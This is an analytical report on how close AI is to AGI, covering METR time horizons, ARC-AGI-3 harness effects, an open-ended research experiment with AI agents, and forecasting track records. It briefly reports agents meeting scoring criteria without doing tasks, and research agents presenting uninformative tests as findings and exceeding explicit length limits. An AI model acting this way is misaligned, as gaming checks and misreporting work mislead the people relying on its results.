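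METR's time-horizon estimates for individual models are less certain than they look, though its revisions don't cast doubt on rapid growth. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR then found a statistical mistake in March. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary of the data, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, and METR's current fit gives a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158.

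A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across 12-hour tasks, but its chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of its failures are therefore on tasks it can't do, and running it again doesn't help with those.

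METR also reports an 80% horizon, the shorter task length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate. The ratio between the two horizons has stayed roughly constant as both have grown. Models have become more reliable at tasks of any given length, but they are about as erratic as before on tasks near the limit of their ability. Even 80% is a low standard for many jobs, such as bookkeeping, where it would mean getting one set of accounts in five wrong. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

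The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a new hire or freelancer would be, so an employee who knows the project might need much less than 12 hours for a "12-hour" task.

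Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the agents had met the scoring criteria without properly doing the task.

On the breadth test, METR has found similar growth in time horizons for other kinds of work, but from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model might manage a day's programming but fail at a task in another field that takes a person a few minutes.

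### Unfamiliar games

Models are trained on an enormous amount of code, which may explain some of their success at programming. The ARC Prize foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games released in March 2026, to test how well a system copes with something new. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work them out by making moves and seeing what changes, then plan how to win. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs. People can solve all of the games.

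When ARC-AGI-3 was released, no leading model reached 1%. Six months later, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports, OpenAI's new flagship model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and passes its moves back. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter harness, its hidden reasoning also carries over from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories so that the model can keep using earlier work.

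OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had passed the first level under official conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, completed all six once OpenAI preserved its reasoning and condensed its history. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, claims an even larger effect for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

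| Model | Harness | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at release, March 2026 | ARC Prize's official harness | About 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strands Agents' own | 99.95%, by the developer's account |

Comparisons across this table are easy to get wrong. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although they came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

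But the higher figure is arguably more relevant to Davidson's definition, because he asks what a program or collection of programs can do, and a model with its harness is a collection of programs. His definition allows the memory to sit in software around the model, as long as nobody has built the answers into that software. ARC Prize is stricter and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. If the Strands figure is right, a model that looked far from human performance in July already had most of what it needed to reach that level.

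Using the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize calculated the median for each level from the people who completed it, out of about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles. It had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way even after machines could finish the games. But Davidson's test of level requires matching the best players, which is much harder than beating the median.

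Each game also has a definite goal and a small grid, and the same move always has the same effect. ARC Prize itself says the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### Open-ended research

Scientific research has no such definite end point, and people disagree about whether AI can do it, partly because they test different things. AI agents have beaten human experts at research tasks where the goal is to improve a single number, such as the training speed of a small language model. Automated systems have also written papers that passed peer review. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop.

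Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that neither success on tasks with a fixed measure nor acceptance at a conference shows much about whether AI can do open-ended research. Tasks with a fixed measure of success leave out the hard choices, such as which hypotheses to test and when to give up on one. Conference acceptance is partly luck. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

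They therefore took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, and gave each question to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, further credits for running experiments, and full access to the web. The papers weren't public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The human researchers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

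The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers said the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled, the evidence didn't support the conclusions, and the writing was hard to follow. One paper did get 3 out of 4 for originality.

The logs help explain what went wrong. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those in the original papers. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, found no effect, and presented that as a real finding, although the data could not show whether an effect existed. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times, and none of the agents' own reviews recommended acceptance.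 The criticisms were often the same as those human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished early with more than half of the model budget unspent, and both exceeded explicit limits on the paper's length.

This evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and people who have spent months on a question may prefer their own way of answering it. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model or harness. But both models are now behind the best available. ARC-AGI-3 scores moved so fast over the same summer that it would be rash to assume Astra would fail in the same way, although the games don't require a player to decide whether a question is worth asking.

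In July, OpenAI made a more favourable claim about its models as researchers, advertising that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its staff several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that this contribution doesn't appear in the 81-page document that OpenAI published about the model. Even if the claim is accurate, Davidson's definition requires AI to replace researchers, not just save them time.

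AI's research record is strongest in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. In September, it announced that an unreleased model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Mondaq's *Special Edition* notes that the second result still has to pass peer review. If either result holds, AI has solved a problem that no human specialist had solved, which is more than the level test requires on that problem. However, someone still chose the problem, and a proof is much easier to check than most research.

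### What the work costs

The agents in the NeurIPS experiment used less than $1,500 worth of calls to the model per paper, plus computing time for the experiments. The total is surely far less than the salaries of researchers over several months. But Davidson's cost test only applies once the work is good enough, and no conference would accept these papers.

ARC-AGI-3 allows a fairer comparison, because on those games the quality is high enough. Astra's best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize had paid its human participants $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and they attempted about nine games per session. That is about $18 for a completed game, so the price of Astra's run would have paid for roughly a thousand games by people, and the test set contains far fewer. On this task Astra matched typical human performance and failed the cost test by a wide margin. (ARC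 Prize also works out the electricity that a human brain would use in a session, at about 0.6 cents. Davidson's definition concerns what it costs to get the work done, so the pay is the relevant figure.)

The cost depends heavily on the harness. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra cost $26,098 in the Standard harness and $17,332 in the Provider Adapter, where it scored much better. With reasoning turned off in the Standard harness, the cost rose to $49,791 and the score was 35.2%, presumably because a model that can't remember or plan takes many unproductive actions.

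For work that consists mainly of writing text or code, however, AI agents are probably already cheaper than a professional when they succeed. The programmer Simon Willison gives Astra's price as $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, a token being a word or part of one. In Beckstead's scenario, an hour of human-level work costs $25. At Astra's price, that buys half a million tokens of output, as much text as several novels, though the customer also pays for input. METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

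### Has AGI already arrived?

Several prominent people said in 2026 that AI had reached AGI. In *Nature*, Chen and colleagues argued that existing systems have general intelligence by reasonable standards, including Alan Turing's. *Well, That Happened Fast*, an essay by Tree of Woe, quotes their starting definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". It also quotes the venture capital firm Sequoia, which called agents that work on long tasks "functionally AGI" while admitting that the definition was elusive.

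Claims of AGI became more prominent after Astra's release in September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. According to Mondaq, Brockman conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" with no single threshold.

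Brockman and Huang had both been more specific earlier in the year. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Brockman put himself "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. He expected AI to be able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer within a couple of years, though with uneven ability. Huang said that AGI already existed because an agent could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but he gave 100,000 such agents zero chance of building Nvidia.

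Given Huang's concession, his earlier claim fails by Davidson's definition, because running a company was one of the four examples from 2021. Brockman's forecast comes closer on breadth, but he expects uneven performance, and Davidson's definition sets a level that must be met on virtually every task. The definition in *Nature* is nearly as broad as Davidson's, with "almost all" in place of "virtually any", but it doesn't require the system to match the best specialist in each task and has no condition about cost. Even if Chen and colleagues are entirely right, AGI as Davidson defines it could still be some way off.

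Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested, in a statement that OpenAI published, but the foundation declined to call it AGI. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote after Astra's result that the evidence was lacking. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Davidson's definition is based on performance rather than learning, so a system that already had every skill could meet it without learning new ones. Success at a set of closed games is weak evidence of AGI under either definition.

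The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has been among the most persistent critics of such claims. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, makes two main objections. The first is that language models only approximate intelligence statistically, and that people who point to their results mistake the approximation for the real thing. This doesn't count against AGI in Davidson's sense, which concerns what programs can do and at what price. A statistical approximation would qualify if it could run a company, write a good novel and do everything else as well as the best people.

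Their other objection, that high scores on selected tests don't establish flexible, dependable performance in the real world, does count, and evidence from METR and the NeurIPS experiment supports it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that benchmarks can also understate what systems do in practice, because they run on low budgets and short time limits. The effect of changing the harness on ARC-AGI-3 is a good example.

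Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also accuse others of redefining AGI to suit present systems, including by equating it with economically useful work. They prefer older accounts that stress adaptability to new conditions. Davidson's wording was public in 2021, before any of these systems existed, so nobody can have fitted it to them. But his estimate was less precise about the milestone than the wording suggests. He acknowledged that minor changes to the milestone might not affect the judgements behind his inputs. He might well have given about 8% for a system that did "almost all" tasks at an ordinary human level, and some people would say such a system already exists.

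On the reading he chose, AI has done best on the test of level. It now outdoes typical people at unfamiliar games and completes many programming tasks that take professionals hours, and it may have solved mathematical problems that had defeated every specialist. In the one direct comparison, however, it did not match specialists at open-ended research. On cost, AI is probably cheaper than people for text and code when it succeeds, but people were far cheaper on ARC-AGI-3. The evidence is weakest on breadth. Failure at research already excludes a large part of cognitive work, and neither METR's tasks nor ARC-AGI-3 covers running a company, writing a novel or being a good parent.

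## How did forecasts of specific AI milestones from those years turn out?

It is too early to evaluate Davidson's 8% estimate, but forecasters in the same period also predicted narrower milestones with earlier dates, such as the best score on a mathematics test by June 2022, and many of those dates have passed. Unlike Davidson, these forecasters could use everything they knew about AI, so their results show how accurately people with that knowledge judged the speed of its progress.

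### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the three researchers whose views had informed Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, commissioned predictions for four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Between 60 and 70 people on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions, forecast the best score that any system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

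Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, from school to professional level. The other two tested vision: one asked systems to recognise actions in short videos, and the other to classify small images that had been altered to fool them. The first results came in a year later:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
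|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. When they made their predictions, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and they did not expect it to reach 52% until 2025. Steinhardt thought even that forecast was surprisingly bold.

The surprise on MATH came from a single paper. On the day the forecasts fell due, Google published Minerva, a language model trained for mathematics, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%. If Google had published a day later, the forecasts would have looked slightly too optimistic for 2022. The size of the error in any one year therefore depends partly on luck, but luck doesn't explain why the forecasts were too low over several years. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%, against a forecast of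 21% from the 2021 contest. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, closed at the start of 2025 with a best score of 94.8%.

Perhaps the forecasters didn't try very hard, since the average payout was about $80 for each benchmark. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a prediction with no such limit from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the best score on MATH would be above 50% by 2026.

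Steinhardt then made his own forecasts and reviewed them in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The June 2023 score on MATH was slightly below his median forecast and the score on MMLU was somewhat above his median, both well within his expected range. The combined forecast of Metaculus users was slightly more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for a second time. In July 2022 their median forecast for the following June was 72.5%, but GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Steinhardt had estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

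Some forecasters corrected themselves within a year of the first surprise. Steinhardt had written down his reasons in advance, and most of the improvements he listed happened, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. He acknowledged that two good forecasts are a short record.

### What the 2022 tournament asked

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered questions about threats to humanity and about nearer-term events in the same fields.

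According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated again and revised their answers. Participants could win prizes for good written arguments and for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Questions about more distant dates, such as 2100, would resolve too late for accuracy prizes, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers.

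Because AGI has no agreed test, one question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about advanced AI, would affirm that it existed. Another asked when a single system would meet four conditions: pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) gives the median answers, along with those from a survey after the tournament:

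| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Year a system meets the four conditions | 2060 | 2046 |
| AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 13% | 20% |

Drawing a straight line between the 2030 and 2050 answers gives a 2036 estimate of about 7% for the superforecasters, close to Davidson's 8%, and about 20% for the AI experts. This comparison is crude, and only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom. But it suggests that Davidson's figure was not unusually low or high compared with estimates from skilled forecasters who, unlike him, took the state of AI into account.

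The superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile, however. They gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050 when Bostrom was the judge, but a 13% chance by 2070 in the later survey, which offered no prizes and involved no discussion. The survey's definition was nearly the same as Beckstead's, requiring cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Even within the survey, about 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only about 26% gave it a probability of 50% or more by 2070. Because the answers were so sensitive to wording, there is no single "superforecaster view" of AGI from 2022 to compare with the 8%.

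In their written arguments, the teams disagreed over inside and outside views. Those who expected AGI sooner pointed to impressive recent progress and to scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly as developers make them larger. Others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past and too little to the longer record. Some teams also cited Cotra and Karnofsky, so the tournament was not wholly independent of the estimates from Open Philanthropy.

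### Which of its forecasts came true?

By mid-2025, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The four AI outcomes that its authors highlight were all ones that both groups had thought unlikely. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

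| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad is a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. None of the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard in 2025 solved the sixth problem, usually the hardest. A year later, according to the forum post *Hurtling through 2026*, several systems got full marks.

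The superforecasters' early answers on MATH were especially poor. Steinhardt found that in the first round they gave a 5% chance that the record would pass 55% in 2024, apparently because they had missed the news that Minerva had just reached 50%. They raised their forecasts by the final round. The AI experts, who may have heard about Minerva in time, had a final median forecast of 80%, still well below the eventual score.

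In 2023, before the tournament's questions had resolved, Steinhardt ranked the AI experts above the superforecasters, using the newer Metaculus forecasts as a stand-in for the results. Those forecasts gave about a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and about a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Each group's 95th percentile was the score it thought had only a 5% chance of being beaten.

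*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites Steinhardt for the claim that experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress, and that the results fell in the far right tail of their predictions. This overstates his findings. He placed the first-year results in the far right tail of the Hypermind forecasters' predictions, and in 2023 he thought the experts had done "pretty well".

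Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists expected faster progress than generalists did in both climate technology and AI, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI. The AI experts' better results may therefore partly reflect optimism about their own field as well as knowledge of it.

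Individual participants in both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this failure partly to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat continuing the trend.

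### The dates that AI researchers gave

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked a different group, researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, a 17% response rate. The survey asked about human-level AI and about when particular tasks would become feasible. Each task's forecast is the date by which it has a 50% chance of being feasible, so about half the tasks should become feasible after their forecast dates even if the forecasts are well calibrated.

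When Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated 32 of the tasks in autumn 2023, the dates had moved earlier by only one year on average. Twenty-one became earlier and 11 later, despite the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. The 2023 dates are thus a fair guide to what researchers thought in 2022, though individual tasks moved by more, and seven of the 39 tasks in the later survey were new. For several of the tasks, events since then give some idea of how the forecasts are doing:

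| Task | 50% date in the 2023 survey | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing site from scratch | By 2028 | Probably feasible, given the programming tasks that agents now complete |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2042 | Not shown; reviewers rejected both papers in the NeurIPS experiment |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 | Probably reached, if OpenAI's recent proofs survive review |
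| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Claimed for Navier–Stokes, but not confirmed |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | No comparable claim |

The mathematical forecasts look much too late. Navier–Stokes is one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, so a confirmed proof would come about 24 years before the forecast date for solving one. Researchers expected such a problem to take longer than almost anything else on the list, including writing a good paper in their own field. That order may be reversed, perhaps because proofs are easier to check.

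No task in the table has missed its date, because the earliest date is still two years away. An older survey provides a fairer mix of hits and misses. Levermore (2023) scored forecasts that researchers made in 2016 for 32 narrow tasks. By his count, their median dates implied that nine tasks should have become feasible by early 2023, and ten had. He also calculated their Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and what happened. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner.

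A score of 0.21 is only a little better than answering 50% every time, but it shows no general tendency to expect AI milestones too late. This was also after ChatGPT's release, and Levermore counted only public achievements, so the true number may have been higher. The large errors came in a narrower area, language models' performance in mathematics and on academic exams.

Some forecast dates had already changed a great deal before the release of the models that caused the most surprise. Researchers in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 gave it the same chance by 2034, which is still eight years away.

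### Where forecasters expected too much

AI fell short of expectations on the altered images in Steinhardt's first contest. A broader analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, published in July 2021 and summarised in Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. People who made AGI estimates in early 2021 therefore had no clear record of underestimating AI to correct for, and the well-known surprises came later.

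By 2025 forecasters had become better at predicting benchmark scores, but not at predicting AI's effects on the economy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix bugs in real software.

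AI enthusiasts underestimated its economic effects. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Steinhardt's benchmarks and the tournament's four AI outcomes don't cover robots or self-driving cars, where optimism about AI has been most costly. A forecaster who was too cautious about mathematics could still have been too optimistic about driving. Davidson's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so this gap matters less for forecasts of AGI in his sense than for forecasts of AI that has to transform the whole economy.

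### From benchmarks to AGI

The AI experts gave each of the tournament's four AI outcomes about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But MATH and the olympiad both test mathematics, and better language models raised the scores on all four. If the four outcomes amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by at most about four to one. The right figure is between the two, probably nearer the lower end.

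Even strong evidence about benchmarks would be weaker evidence about AGI. Two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI, because one thinks most of the difficult work would remain even after high scores. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher scores on some benchmarks, but they were no more accurate overall than people who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of the long-term risks to humanity.

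AI researchers' forecasts for specific tasks are only loosely connected to their forecasts for AGI. Between 2022 and 2023, their dates for individual tasks moved an average of one year earlier, while their date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Most of that 13-year change can't have come from the new dates for individual tasks. In the 2023 survey, researchers also put the automation of every occupation at 2116, although Grace and colleagues consider the two milestones very similar. Researchers' opinions about AGI seem to depend on their general impression of recent models and on how the question is phrased.

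These results don't directly test Davidson's calculation, because he excluded what AI could do. They are more relevant to an adjustment that many readers would have made in 2021, lowering his estimate (from 8% to 2%, for example) out of confidence that AGI was still years away. No AGI by his definition has arrived, so that confidence has been justified so far. But much of it rested on judgements about which tasks were far beyond AI, the kind of forecast that turned out worst. On mathematics, those judgements were wrong by years or decades.

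## What do forecasters say now, and how far is 8% from their views?

Nearly all the main current forecasts imply a higher chance of AGI by 2036 than Davidson's 8%, but the size of the gap varies, partly because forecasters define AGI differently. Users of one large forecasting site put the chance above 50%, while a panel of experts puts it below 20%.

### The latest figures

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 round. AGI meant an AI system on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times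 as much as the equivalent human labour. The panel estimated the chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year this would happen if it did. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters answered 80% and 2047.

The 2050 date often loses its condition when people quote it, as in the summary by Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. But the experts also left a 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Once that is included, their chance of AGI reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The same adjustment turns their 25% by 2039 into about 20%, so their figure for 2036 must be lower than that. (Multiplying two medians is only approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.)

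Metaculus has two questions about AGI, each with a fixed list of tests that a single system must pass. The tests in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) are a fairly easy version of the Turing test, some language puzzles, a school mathematics exam and the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The tests in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) are harder, and include a long Turing test and the assembly of a model car by a robot. In June 2026, Metaculus users' median date for weakly general AI was June 2028. In October 2025, their median date for general AI was June 2033.

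The site also publishes quartiles, which give rough probabilities for arrival by 2036. The same forecasts put the probability of weakly general AI by March 2032 at 75%, so the probability by 2036 was above that. For general AI, the probability didn't reach 75% until June 2045, so by 2036 it was between 50% and 75%.

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about human-level AI since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round, published in September 2026 using answers from December 2024. Its main milestone is high-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. Only about 10% of those invited replied.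 AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Its members define AGI as an AI that equals or beats the best human specialists at nearly every kind of intellectual work. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives two members' median forecasts for AGI as of January. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, had a median of December 2030, and Eli Lifland had a median of January 2035. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier in April, and another update in August moved them slightly earlier again.

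The August update also clarified that the group's dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier posts had left this unclear, and members had been assuming different things. A forecast that allowed for regulation or a pause would give later dates.

Some forecasts are more extreme than any of these. *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027". Lee points out that it doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction properly. By the report's own marking, two of its ten predictions for the previous year were right, five partly right and three wrong. At the other end, a commenter on the forum post *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. Better-known sceptics' views are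 harder to compare. Gary Marcus, for instance, dismissed a 2025 prediction of rapid progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy" without giving a date of his own.

| Forecast | Event | Median | Condition | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | 2050 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists (80% likely) | Below about 20% |
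| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 | The same | Not published |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI, June 2026 | One system passes four fairly easy tests | June 2028 | None | Over 75% |
| Metaculus, general AI, October 2025 | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | June 2033 | None | 50–75% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Science continues without disruption | Below 50% |
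| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2029 | Left unclear until the August update | Over 50% |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland, April 2026 | The same | About mid-2033 | The same | Over 50% |
| Forum commenter, 2026 | AGI | None given | None | Far below 0.01%, by the end of 2035 |

### How the dates have moved

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a shift in AGI forecasts over the past five years, from mid-century toward the near term. That is right overall, but the dates have not moved steadily in one direction. The table below gives the median dates from the four forecasts with the fullest records, with the month of each forecast in brackets.

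| Period | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Metaculus, weakly general AI | Metaculus, general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | About 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 (Aug) | 2060 | – | – |
| 2022 | 2027 (Dec) | 2050 (Jul) | – | – |
| 2023 | 2027 (Nov) | – | January 2026 (Jul) | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 (Jan) | 2032 (Dec) | December 2026 (Dec) | April 2030 (Feb) |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 (Aug) | 2033 (Jul) | May 2027 (Jul) | July 2032 (Aug) |
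| Autumn 2025 | 2030 (Nov) | 2035 (Nov) | October 2027 (Oct) | June 2033 (Oct) |
| Spring and summer 2026 | Mid-2029 (Apr) | Mid-2033 (Apr) | June 2028 (Jun) | – |

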